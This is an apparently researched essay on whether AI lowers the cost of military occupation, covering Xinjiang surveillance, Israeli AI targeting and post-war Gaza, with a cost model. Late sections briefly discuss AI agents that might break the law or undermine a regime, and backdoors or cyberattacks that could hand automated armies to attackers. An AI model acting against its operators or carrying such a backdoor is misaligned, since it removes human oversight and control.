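In December 2019 Chinese officials announced that everyone in the training centers had "graduated," which for some meant prison. Probe International's *Voices from China* (2026) summarizes the testimony of Zhang, a former village policeman who fled China in late 2023. Zhang had moved Uyghurs from the camps to detention centers, and many of them later received prison sentences. He estimated that the state had interned about a quarter of the adults in his village, and said officials had destroyed records of it. The summary describes a shift from open violence to less visible control.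 This is one man's account, but a government that has already imprisoned or frightened its likely opponents may well need fewer visible checkpoints.

The policy's official aims have not changed. The Xinjiang Finance Department's *关于2025年自治区预算执行情况和2026年自治区预算草案的报告* (2026), a budget report from January, still calls social stability and lasting order the region's general goal. It is not publicly known how much of the work is now done by software. The regional police department declined to disclose even its functions and structure in its accounts for 2025 (Xinjiang Public Security Department's *2025年度部门决算公开说明*).

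In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. The request is evidence that someone was planning such a system, but not that the police ever used one.

### What China had that most occupiers lack

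China had governed Xinjiang for more than sixty years when Chen arrived. It already had courts, schools, identity cards and household registers there, and officials in every district. The Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan had to build or repair such systems during a war. The Chinese state could also draw on millions of residents who were not targets of the campaign, because Uyghurs made up slightly less than half of Xinjiang's population in 2015.

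The rest of China could also help fund Xinjiang's government. The central government gave the region 398.9 billion yuan in 2025, according to the regional finance chief's report on the accounts, *关于2025年自治区本级决算（草案）的报告* (Liu, 2026). That was about one and a half times what the region raised itself. Xinhua's *19 Chinese provinces, municipalities allocate 19.7b yuan in 2025* (2026) reported that nineteen other provinces and cities contributed a further 19.7 billion. Few foreign occupiers would spend so much for so long, and their own voters or newspapers might object to the camps.

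The state also did not have to defeat a large insurgency before installing cameras and sending officials into homes. Some Uyghurs had joined armed groups in Syria, but no neighboring government armed or sheltered Uyghur militants the way Pakistan had the Taliban.

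## Surveillance and AI targeting in the Palestinian territories

Israel captured the West Bank and the Gaza Strip in 1967, and few governments have watched a hostile population so closely for so long. In the West Bank it combines surveillance with soldiers, checkpoints and the help of Palestinian police. It withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and then watched the territory mostly from outside. Hamas, an Islamist movement committed to armed struggle against Israel, took over Gaza in 2007. On October 7, 2023, Hamas and other militants broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

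### Permits, cameras and phone calls in the West Bank

About 3 million Palestinians live in the West Bank, along with roughly 500,000 Israeli settlers. Agreements in the 1990s put the Palestinian Authority, a self-governing body with its own police, in charge of the main towns. Israel kept direct control of about 60 percent of the land, and its troops still raid the towns.

Israel controls the population register and decides who may enter Israel to work. Before October 2023, well over 100,000 West Bank Palestinians had permits to work in Israel or the settlements. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, could refuse a permit without explaining why. The Israeli sociologist Yael Berda, who had represented applicants as a lawyer, found that Shin Bet also offered permits in exchange for information. Israel could use permits to coerce individuals, because a worker who came under suspicion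 could lose his income. It lost much of this leverage when it suspended most permits after the October 7 attack.

In early 2025 the United Nations counted 849 checkpoints, gates and other obstacles to movement in the West Bank. At some of them, cameras identify people by their faces. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that soldiers were photographing Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf, and that units competed to take the most pictures. The app searched a database and showed a color that told soldiers whether to arrest the person, detain them or let them pass. The army told the Post that its surveillance was part of routine work against terrorism. In 2023 Amnesty International described a related system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron, which added unfamiliar faces to its records.

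In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's eavesdropping agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. This let officers go back through the calls of someone who had only just attracted their attention. One source said that when the army wanted to arrest a person without a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the recordings. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the report and cut off some services to Israel's defense ministry.

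Surveillance can also help Israel recruit informers. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 refused to do further work against Palestinians. They said the unit collected private information about innocent people and that Israel used it to pressure some of them into collaborating. The army said it had no record of the violations they described.

### The police and soldiers behind the cameras

The Palestinian Authority has roughly 30,000 to 35,000 police and security officers in the West Bank. They share intelligence with Israel and arrest members of Hamas, which drove the Authority's forces out of Gaza in 2007. The Authority's leaders have their own reasons to suppress Hamas, but many Palestinians see this work as collaboration with the occupation.

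The Authority also has a weak claim to speak for the people it polices. Palestinians last elected a legislature in 2006, when Hamas won, according to CBS News' *Palestinian Authority president postpones legislative elections another year*. President Mahmoud Abbas scheduled a new vote for November 2026, then postponed it until late 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Palestinian President Abbas postpones legislative elections until late 2027* reports that his government blamed Israeli attacks, restrictions on movement and Israel's withholding of Palestinian revenue. Abbas may also have feared losing. But Israel does collect customs duties on the Authority's behalf, and withholding them makes it harder for the Authority to pay police who do work that Israeli soldiers would otherwise do.

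In December 2024 the Palestinian Authority's forces tried to take back the Jenin refugee camp from militants. They had not succeeded six weeks later, when the Israeli army moved in. Its operations in Jenin and other northern camps displaced about 40,000 people.

According to Israeli press reports, the army kept about 13 battalions in the West Bank before a wave of attacks in the spring of 2022, and about 25 in 2023. At perhaps 500 soldiers each, 25 battalions would be around 12,500 troops, or 4 for every thousand Palestinians, which is close to the American ratio in Japan in 1945. Adding the Palestinian Authority's forces brings the total to about 15 per thousand, not counting Israel's paramilitary Border Police. Many of the soldiers guard settlements and roads, so the figure partly reflects the troops needed to keep settlers there. Even so, the number of battalions nearly doubled while facial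 recognition was spreading.

### How the October 7 attack succeeded

Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza in 2021 that cost more than $1 billion. The barrier had cameras, radar, remote-controlled guns and an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnels. Israel also intercepted calls and flew drones over the territory.

The New York Times reported that more than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages that described much of what later happened. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported unusual training.

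The Israeli army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders believed Hamas wanted calm and economic benefits and was not interested in a full-scale war. They thought it could cross the border at no more than eight points, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. The night before the attack, Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Officers noticed and discussed this, but they had seen it before without an attack, and they decided to wait until morning.

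Hamas had encouraged the mistake by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another militant group in 2022 and 2023, and by negotiating for more work permits. Israel could see that Hamas was holding back but not why.

In an inquiry published a week after the army's, Shin Bet accepted that it had failed to give warning. It also said that limits on its operations in Gaza had made it hard to recruit and run human sources there. It criticized the government's policy of buying quiet, which had let Hamas build up its forces, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office rejected that criticism. Each agency was investigating itself and had a reason to spread the blame. In *The Hamas-Israel War* (2025), Satloff noted that Israelis still disagreed over whether and how to hold an official state inquiry.

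At dawn, Hamas fired thousands of rockets, which sent soldiers into shelters. Its drones and snipers disabled cameras, communications towers and the remote-controlled guns, and its fighters then blew and bulldozed holes in the fence. The army had fewer than 800 soldiers on the border to face about 5,000 attackers, who came in several waves. Commanders had kept the garrison small because they relied on the barrier, so once the attackers disabled its cameras and guns, there were too few troops to stop them.

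### What the target systems did

After the attack, Israel set out to destroy Hamas as a military force and as a government. It already had software for finding targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the army had once identified about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system had produced 100 a day during a short war in 2021.

War on the Rocks' *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (2025) describes software that combined phone records, social networks and intercepted messages to propose targets. One system, Gospel, mainly recommended buildings. Another, Lavender, scored people on how likely they were to be militants. Israel carried out 15,000 strikes in the first 35 days of the Gaza war, nearly 430 a day.

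The most detailed account of Lavender comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine in 2024. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its use after checking a sample and finding that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. Officers then spent as little as 20 seconds on each target, often just confirming that the target was a man. They also said the army would accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

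If these figures are right, the list would have contained about 3,700 people who were not militants even by the army's definition. One officer taking 20 seconds per name could have approved the entire list in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour per name, the same officer would have needed more than 18 years of full-time work. Much of the speed therefore came from the decision to spend so little time checking each name.

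The army disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify every target independently. The accounts may differ partly because one describes the rules and the other what officers did under pressure. War on the Rocks recommends that armies keep records of the data behind each recommendation and of when people overruled it. Israel has not published such records, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

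It is also hard to know whether the software made strikes more or less accurate than human planning. War on the Rocks notes that civilians made up about 773 of the 1,400 Palestinians killed in the war of 2008–09 (55 percent) and 1,462 of the 2,251 killed in 2014 (65 percent). By October 2025 the death toll in Gaza was above 67,000. An Israeli official put Hamas's losses at about 20,000, according to ynetnews' *Hamas still has up to 20,000 fighters*. These two figures suggest that around 70 percent of the dead were civilians, although they come from opposing sides and leave out the losses of other armed groups. There is no sign here that AI reduced the civilian share, but the army had also loosened its rules on civilian deaths, which would have increased the toll however targets were found.

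### What the war achieved

In September 2025 Netanyahu listed five principles for ending the war. A ceasefire began the following month under President Trump's 20-point plan. In December Satloff judged that Israel had achieved two of the five aims, and a year later the total was still two.

| Israel's aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Return of the hostages | Achieved through the ceasefire deal |
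| A security perimeter inside Gaza | Achieved; the army holds more than 60 percent of the territory |
| Disarmament of Hamas | Not achieved; Hamas says it accepts a plan that Israel has rejected |
| Demilitarization of Gaza | Partly achieved; Hamas has lost most of its rockets but is rebuilding tunnels |
| Civilian rule by neither Hamas nor the Palestinian Authority | Not achieved; the planned committee has not taken over |

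Israel went back to holding ground with soldiers, and the perimeter needs a large garrison. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Three years after Oct. 7, Hamas still rules Gaza*, reports that Israel was keeping two divisions at about 30 outposts there. An Israeli official told him that defense no longer began at the border fence.

The official cited by ynetnews thought Hamas had 10,000 to 20,000 trained fighters left after the ceasefire. In April 2026 other officials claimed it had 27,000, more than the estimated 25,000 before the war, but The Jerusalem Post suspected that such figures were meant to justify renewed fighting. Many of the fighters are new recruits. Ben Kimon's sources said Hamas lacked the weapons to arm everyone who wanted to join, and that visible training would draw an Israeli strike. In October, Israeli officials thought Hamas could raid a base or abduct soldiers but could not repeat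 the 2023 attack on the same scale (Eichner and Ben Kimon, 2026, *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?*).

Israel still kills Hamas members when it finds them. It killed about 70 in the month before Ben Kimon's article, including three brigade commanders. Officials of the Board of Peace, the body Trump created to carry out his plan, said Hamas could recruit 100 young people for each member killed. This is surely an exaggeration, since it would mean 7,000 recruits a month, and Reuters estimated only 10,000 to 15,000 for the whole war.

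### Who governs Gaza

Nearly all of Gaza's 2.1 million people live in the part that Hamas governs. About 80,000 Hamas operatives and officials were working there in November, and 22 municipalities and 17 ministries had reopened, according to Ben Kimon's *גיוס הפעילים במסגדים והמיסים למחבלים* (2026). ynetnews' *Hamas survived Israel’s military assault* (2026) reports that Hamas had collected as much as $100 million in taxes on imported goods since the ceasefire. Israel uses some of the best scanners in the world to inspect the roughly 600 trucks that enter each day, but scanning cannot stop Hamas from taxing the food once it is inside.

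In July, Hamas formally dissolved its government. The Washington Institute's *One Year After the Gaza Ceasefire (Part 2)* argues that this helped Hamas because it could keep control through local officials without being blamed for poor services. Its control is uneven. In the north and south, where clans and criminals have grown stronger, it has few visible police and relies on a secret unit to punish dissent. After the ceasefire it also publicly executed suspected collaborators, which would discourage people from informing for Israel.

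Israel's defense minister, Yoav Gallant, warned the cabinet in March 2024 that Hamas would survive unless Israel created an alternative government. Netanyahu ruled out the Palestinian Authority, and Israel instead supported local armed groups, which never became a government. When Israeli troops left an area, Hamas came back. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that this style of targeting leaves no room to ask why the enemy fights. Targeting also could not replace the clerks and police Hamas employed.

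Trump's plan assigns that work to a committee of 14 Palestinian specialists with no party ties. By late August none of them had entered Gaza, according to the International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026). On July 30 the Board of Peace announced that Hamas had agreed to hand over its heavy weapons and register its light ones while Israeli troops gradually withdrew. Israel insisted that Hamas first give up every weapon and tunnel, and on August 3 the Board adopted that position.

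The dispute is largely about whether each side can trust the other to follow through. If Hamas disarms first, it has to trust Israel to withdraw, and its members would be exposed to local gangs that Israel supports. If Israel withdraws first, it gives up its main leverage and has to trust an organization that deceived it in 2023. Israeli strikes have killed more than 1,200 people since the ceasefire, and Israel says Hamas has violated the deal too. Chatham House's *By agreeing to disarm, Hamas is trying to call Israel's bluff* (2026) expected both sides to keep delaying. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* that Hamas repeated on November 30 that it accepted a disarmament plan.

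An international force might provide some of the missing assurance, but it will start small. Israel's security cabinet approved a pilot deployment on November 29, and the force's American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, said on December 3 that up to 500 troops could arrive within 60 days. Geo News' *Int'l force for Gaza says aims to deploy up to 500 troops* (2026) lists Kosovo, Morocco, Albania, Egypt and Jordan as contributors. *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that Israel says the force's only mission is to disarm Hamas, while the force's UN mandate also covers borders, aid and police training. Naharnet's *US general says 500 troops could deploy to Gaza in 60 days* (2026) reports that its rules require troops to act defensively. They will begin in Rafah, a ruined city under Israeli control, where they will meet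 few civilians and probably few Hamas fighters.

### Can Israel contain resistance indefinitely?

Some Israeli strategists think a state in Israel's position can do no better than containment. In their 2014 article *Mowing the Grass*, Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir argued that Israel's enemies were too hostile for a settlement, so Israel should weaken them periodically and accept that they would recover.

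The West Bank is the best evidence for containment. Israel has held it for nearly 60 years, and the last large uprising there ended in 2005. Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar hoped for another in 2023, but Satloff notes that West Bank Palestinians generally stayed out of the war, even though polls showed substantial support for Hamas. Surveillance made it harder for them to organize.

This surveillance probably was not the main cause of the quiet in the West Bank. The uprising subsided after Israeli troops reoccupied the cities in 2002, arrested thousands of people and began building a barrier, long before soldiers carried facial recognition on their phones. The Authority's police then took over some of the security work. Gaza offers a rough comparison, since the same Israeli agencies watched both territories. Israel failed there after it withdrew its troops and lost many of its human sources. But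 Hamas also had its own government and army in Gaza, so the difference in surveillance cannot fully explain the failure.

Critics think containment has replaced a political settlement and become fragile as a result. War on the Rocks calls Israel's approach to both territories "coercive stability," meant to deter Palestinians rather than reconcile with them. On this view, a quiet year may only show that people are afraid or that an enemy is preparing, as Hamas was before October 2023. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Hamas has grown more active in the West Bank after almost 15 relatively calm years, and Satloff warned that the territory was near its breaking point.

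Containment has lasted in the West Bank, but it has depended on soldiers and on the Palestinian police, whose government is losing money and support. If the police force collapsed, Israel would have to replace tens of thousands of officers, and fewer of its reservists are now reporting for duty.

The critics also assume that a settlement was possible. The last large uprising began in 2000, while Israel and the Palestinians were still negotiating, and Hamas opposed the peace process throughout. But the last serious talks broke down in 2014, and as long as the West Bank was quiet and Hamas seemed deterred, Israeli governments had little reason to start new ones.

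## What holding a territory costs and which costs AI could lower

A state that captures a territory has to pay soldiers, police and officials to keep it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the territory yields and on what those people and their equipment could be doing instead. AI could make holding the territory more worthwhile by doing some of their work, but it could also make those people and their equipment more valuable elsewhere.

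### Why rich countries stopped conquering

Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful countries no longer conquer weaker ones whose wealth would be easy to take. In their model, the cost of a conquest is the quantity of people and equipment it uses, multiplied by what each could earn at home. As a country becomes more productive, it needs fewer people for a conquest but gives up more for each person it sends.

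As a made-up example, suppose holding a province takes 100,000 people who would each produce $50,000 a year at home. The occupation costs $5 billion a year in lost output. A generation later, each person would produce $100,000 a year at home, and better military technology lets 80,000 people hold the province. The cost has still risen to $8 billion a year. It would have stayed at $5 billion only if 50,000 people were enough.

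Since at least 1950, most investment in innovation has gone into civilian technology. Coe and Markowitz therefore expect conquest to have become less profitable as countries grew richer. To test this, they use the costs of comparable wars to estimate how profitable conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas would be for the United States and for Iraq, a much less productive country. They find that higher productivity reduces the profits enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's highly productive countries. Even a conquest that looks profitable can fail if other countries reverse it, as they did after Iraq seized Kuwait.

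The model suggests that AI won't necessarily make conquest profitable. If AI doubles what both an office worker and a soldier in an occupied city can do, the cost of control stays the same. AI lowers that cost only if it improves the work of control more than other work, or if machines become so plentiful that sending some abroad doesn't reduce output at home.

### How many people it takes

The usual estimate is that holding a territory takes 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. It goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which argued that the number depends on the size of the population rather than the number of guerrillas, because most of the force protects and controls civilians. Britain had about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people in Malaya in 1952, and about the same in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. India used 5.7 per 1,000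 against Sikh militants in Punjab. By comparison, the United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in normal times.

Quinlivan said that these cases illustrated his argument without proving it. The US Army and Marine Corps nevertheless put 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants into their 2006 counterinsurgency manual as a minimum. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010) tested the figure on 41 conflicts since the Second World War. It estimated a 50 percent chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 and a 75 percent chance with 40, which implies roughly 55 percent with 20.

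Those odds are generous because Kneece and colleagues counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents did not win militarily, even when the outcome was indecisive. They also counted only the population where the fighting was, while most other studies counted the whole country's. Three campaigns with more than 50 troops per 1,000 people still failed, and Kneece and colleagues concluded that strategy and politics mattered at least as much as troop numbers. The Army and Marine Corps dropped the benchmark when they revised the manual in 2014, according to Small Wars Journal.

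Soldiers also need time at home. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier has only 12 months between deployments. Keeping 150,000 soldiers abroad at this pace therefore requires an army of 450,000. Machines would not need time at home, though they would need repairs.

### An example with 30 million people

In *Estimating Funding for Afghanistan* (2009), Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American research institute, divided American war budgets by the number of troops deployed. The average was about $556,000 per soldier per year in Iraq and $1.1 million in Afghanistan. Fuel alone cost $200,000 to $350,000, because each soldier used about 8,000 gallons a year and armed escorts had to protect the fuel convoys.

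The example below uses the lower figure, for Iraq, and assumes that the whole territory needs policing.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Security personnel | 20 per 1,000 people, or 600,000 | The 2006 manual's minimum |
| Foreign soldiers among them | 150,000 | About the size of the coalition force in Iraq |
| Yearly cost of a foreign soldier | $560,000 | Harrison's average for Iraq, rounded |
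| Local officials | 10 per 1,000 people, or 300,000 | Invented |
| Yearly cost of a local officer, soldier or official | $12,000 | Invented |
| Output of the territory | $5,000 per person, or $150 billion a year | Invented |
| Share the occupier takes | 30 percent, or $45 billion a year | Roughly what France paid in 1941, allowing for the black market |
| Yearly cost of AI and machines that replace one person | $20,000 | Invented |

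Assume also that AI replaces foreigners and locals in equal proportion, and that the machines do the work just as well.

| | No AI | Half replaced | Nine-tenths replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign soldiers | 150,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| Local staff | 750,000 | 375,000 | 75,000 |
| Cost of people | $93 billion | $46.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Cost of machines | – | $9 billion | $16.2 billion |
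| Income from the territory | $45 billion | $45 billion | $45 billion |
| Yearly result | –$48 billion | –$10.5 billion | +$19.5 billion |

Replacing half of the staff with AI saves the occupier $37.5 billion a year, but the occupation breaks even only when AI has replaced about 64 percent of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Half replaced | Nine-tenths replaced |
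|---|---|---|
| The territory needs 40 security personnel per 1,000 people, a quarter of them foreign | –$61.2 billion | –$0.2 billion |
| Each remaining foreign soldier costs 60 percent more | –$35.7 billion | +$14.5 billion |
| Each machine could earn $60,000 a year at home | –$28.5 billion | –$12.9 billion |
| Resistance halves the income from the territory | –$33 billion | –$3 billion |

The second row is included because costs may not fall in proportion to the number of soldiers, since bases, aircraft and supply lines still cost money when fewer people use them. The average cost of an American soldier in Afghanistan rose from about $1.3 million to $2.1 million in the 2014 budget, as the force was shrinking, according to CSBA's *Each U.S. Troop In Afghanistan Now Costs $2.1 Million*.

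The third row applies Coe and Markowitz's model. If the occupier cannot easily obtain more machines, using one that costs $20,000 to run but could earn $60,000 in a factory effectively costs it $60,000. If machines replace nine-tenths of the staff, the occupation stops being profitable once each machine's running cost, or what it could earn elsewhere, exceeds about $44,000 a year.

These figures exclude the invasion, the deaths, and sanctions by other countries. A government may also want a territory for reasons other than money, in which case it might stay if its losses shrank, even if it made no profit.

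### Finding opponents

The case for large savings is strongest in surveillance, which once required huge numbers of people to listen to calls and read letters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of watching a population. Software can transcribe every call, follow a car across a city and search years of records in seconds. An occupier would rely less on local informers and be less hindered by not knowing the language.

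Lian and Jason Anastasopoulos, political scientists who study authoritarian rule, reply that dangerous opponents are rare. If 3,000 of the territory's 30 million people are planning attacks, and software judges 99 percent of people correctly, it will flag 2,970 of the plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Only about one in a hundred of those flagged will be a real threat.

If checking each flag takes two working days, as in the earlier example from Xinjiang, one scan of the population would occupy about 2,400 officials for a year, which a large police force could manage. If the software scanned everyone weekly and flagged different innocent people each time, checking the flags would take about 126,000 officials, more than the entire staff remaining in the example after AI has replaced nine-tenths of them. Other software could do some of the checking, but it would often rely on the same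 records and repeat the same mistakes.

More accurate software would change this arithmetic. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 3,000 false alarms, and half the flags would be correct. Lian and Anastasopoulos therefore go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change it. They argue more convincingly that this accuracy is hard to reach. There are few real plotters to train the software on, and people change their habits once they work out what attracts attention.

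AI is good at recognizing people the state already suspects. This is more useful to a government with decades of records, like China's in Xinjiang, than to an army that has just arrived.

Fear makes it harder to tell how many opponents remain. Lian and Anastasopoulos cite the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, in which people feign loyalty while hiding their grievances. Belief in an all-seeing system can keep people obedient even where nobody is watching, which saves the ruler money. But the ruler then cannot tell where people are content and where they are only frightened. If an occupier withdrew its police from every quiet district, it might include some that may be quiet only because the police are there.

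### Policing the streets

After a suspect is found, someone still has to arrest him. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that even with surveillance, autocrats still rely on enforcers who can shirk, disobey or defect.

Robots might remove much of this problem. Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on a world politics blog, pointed out that riot-control robots could be useful to a ruler even if people had to operate them remotely. The ruler could use fewer operators than the police they replaced, and digital records would show which operators had held back. The operators could also work unarmed in a few buildings, watched by a small number of armed loyalists. Because their own lives would not be at risk, they could wait longer before using force and kill fewer people whose deaths might rally a crowd.

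Unmanned weapons have spread quickly since then. Ukraine produced nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index. One Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, can identify 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its radio signal. RUSI, a British defense research institute, reports that China is training robots for combat.

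Recognizing an insurgent dressed as a farmer is much harder than recognizing a tank, though, and an occupier also needs to search homes, guard prisoners and calm arguments. Drones that can only watch or kill would replace the pilots and gunners in the example, but few of the police. An occupier that used them for ordinary policing would have to either ignore an offense or kill the offender.

Supply is another obstacle. RUSI reports that fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 unmanned systems ordered under a Pentagon drone program had arrived by mid-2026. Replacing nine-tenths of the staff in the example would take 810,000 machines, although much of the office work would require only software.

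Insurgents would also try to destroy the machines. Suppose a police robot costs $40,000 to buy and nothing to run. If it lasts two years, it costs $20,000 a year, as in the example. If insurgents wreck the average robot in less than about 11 months, the yearly cost passes $44,000 and the occupation is no longer profitable. Ukraine and Russia use up drones far faster than that, but an occupied city would usually be less dangerous than their front line.

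### Running the administration

An occupier has to collect taxes, issue permits and pay salaries. AI can read the local language, process forms at any hour and compare a firm's tax return with its bank records. An occupier with good software would therefore depend less on local officials than the Germans did in France or the Americans did in Japan. The software could also flag implausible records, such as the Afghan police payroll that showed nearly everyone present on the day the country fell.

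The software would still depend on what people entered into it. Lian and Anastasopoulos argue that officials in a dictatorship supply whatever numbers their superiors want, leaving out incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating threats when they demand vigilance. Firms that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how well those systems work.

Local officials can also use an automated system for their own purposes. During the pandemic, people in China could travel only if a health code on their phones was the right color. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. The software worked as those officials intended, but the public learned that officials could use a health measure against people for political reasons.

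An occupier could reduce such abuses by letting fewer people change the records, but it would then have fewer local staff to notice errors, such as a tax bill for a shop that has burned down. Taxes are easiest to automate where people work for large firms and use banks, which is also where Liberman thought conquest was most profitable. In a poor country where most trade is in cash, tax collectors still have to visit markets in person.

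### Replacing the people who can refuse

In the example, the 750,000 local staff cost $9 billion a year, while the 150,000 foreign soldiers cost $84 billion. Replacing nine-tenths of the soldiers and none of the local staff would reduce the total to $20.1 billion a year, while replacing nine-tenths of both groups would reduce it only to $25.5 billion. At these prices, an occupier would replace local police and clerks only because it did not trust them.

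Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal now limits what rulers can do. A general who wants to seize power, for example, needs troops to follow him, and some may refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that dictators would no longer depend on other people if obedient AI could perform the state's main functions.

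The argument concerns domestic rulers, but it also applies to occupiers. Local police can warn a suspect before a raid, and a garrison can negotiate its surrender, as Afghan garrisons did in 2021. Machines have no families for insurgents to threaten, and they will not surrender just because the next outpost seems likely to.

Iran shows how much can depend on whether people are willing to shoot. The government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who defied its dress code, but many women went on defying it. In January 2026 the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. According to Lian and Anastasopoulos, the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. They take this as evidence of AI's limits. It is also a reason to worry about machines that could do the shooting,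 because the Iranian government needed thousands of men to obey orders to shoot.

AI might refuse repressive orders as well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. A passage from it, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who might "refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such a rule could matter if a few companies supplied most of the world's capable AI. But a government could train its own model without the rule, or break a repressive task into steps that each looked harmless.

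*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they will not be able to keep the AI aligned with their wishes. AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime, and a state cannot punish them as it would a disloyal official. This is a real risk for a ruler who relies on AI he does not understand. Still, human subordinates are unreliable too, and a ruler might accept some strange behavior from machines if they were less likely than people to overthrow him.

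A more immediate danger is that an enemy takes control of the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that insiders, hidden backdoors or a cyberattack could turn an automated army over to someone else. The Taliban had to persuade Afghan garrisons to surrender one at a time, but an attacker who broke into the system running a robot garrison might capture all of it at once. The occupier could split control of its forces among separate systems, but it would then need more trusted engineers, who could also refuse orders or change sides.

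Replacing local people also creates opponents. Automating 90% of the local jobs in the example would put 675,000 people out of work, many of them with police or military training, much as the 2003 order disbanding the Iraqi army did. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts the same problem across whole economies, as AI leaves authoritarian states with more unemployed and angry citizens. An occupier could keep paying its former staff, which would cost up to $8.1 billion a year in the example, but it would lose the information and local standing they provided.

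### Outside support for the resistance

Insurgents last longer when a neighboring country gives them weapons and somewhere to hide. AI could help cut off that support by making the border harder to cross. Meserole wrote in 2018 that Anduril was building an electronic barrier in Texas and that it had proved effective at detecting illegal crossings. A few teams responding to alerts could cover a stretch of border that once needed constant patrols.

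The Taliban's leaders were safe in Pakistan because the United States was unwilling to fight a war there, and better sensors would not have changed that. A barrier full of sensors can also lead a government to station too few soldiers behind the barrier, as Israel did before Hamas attacked from Gaza in 2023.

Foreign supporters can use AI too. Meserole thought cheap, widely available AI could help insurgents slightly more than governments, because insurgents could build autonomous weapons nearly as good as a government's for much less money. He expected insurgencies to grow stronger in weak states and to have less room to operate elsewhere. An occupied country recovering from a war would probably be a weak state.

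In the war on Iran, cheap drones helped use up about half of the American stock of Patriot interceptors, according to RUSI. Insurgents with a foreign supplier could use similar drones to threaten power stations and tax offices. They would need to destroy only a few of these sites to make the occupier protect them all. Drone designs and software are also much harder to stop at a border than crates of rifles.

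### Political support at home

Mack argues that big nations lose small wars because people at home grow tired of the cost. Machines could weaken that pressure. Palladium's *War by Other Means* describes a vision of American foreign policy in which unmanned weapons replace troops abroad without weakening deterrence. In the example, the number of foreign soldiers falls from 150,000 to 15,000, so far fewer families would have someone at risk and the government would not need a draft.

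Voters care about more than casualties. The war on Iran probably hurt the Republicans at the polls even though few American troops died in its heaviest phase. An occupation that lost $10.5 billion a year, as the example does with half the staff replaced, would compete for money with everything else a government could buy. Leaders who don't face elections have more freedom, though Portuguese military officers overthrew their government in 1974 during a long colonial war.

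If machines made an occupation painless for the occupier's public, the people living under it would have less reason to believe it would ever end. In Edelstein's study, occupations that faced such doubts usually failed. Democratic occupiers' promises to leave have had some credibility because everyone could see that their voters wanted the troops back. A government that could stay for decades without losing soldiers would find it harder to make that promise credible, and local leaders who had been waiting for it to leave might decide to fight.
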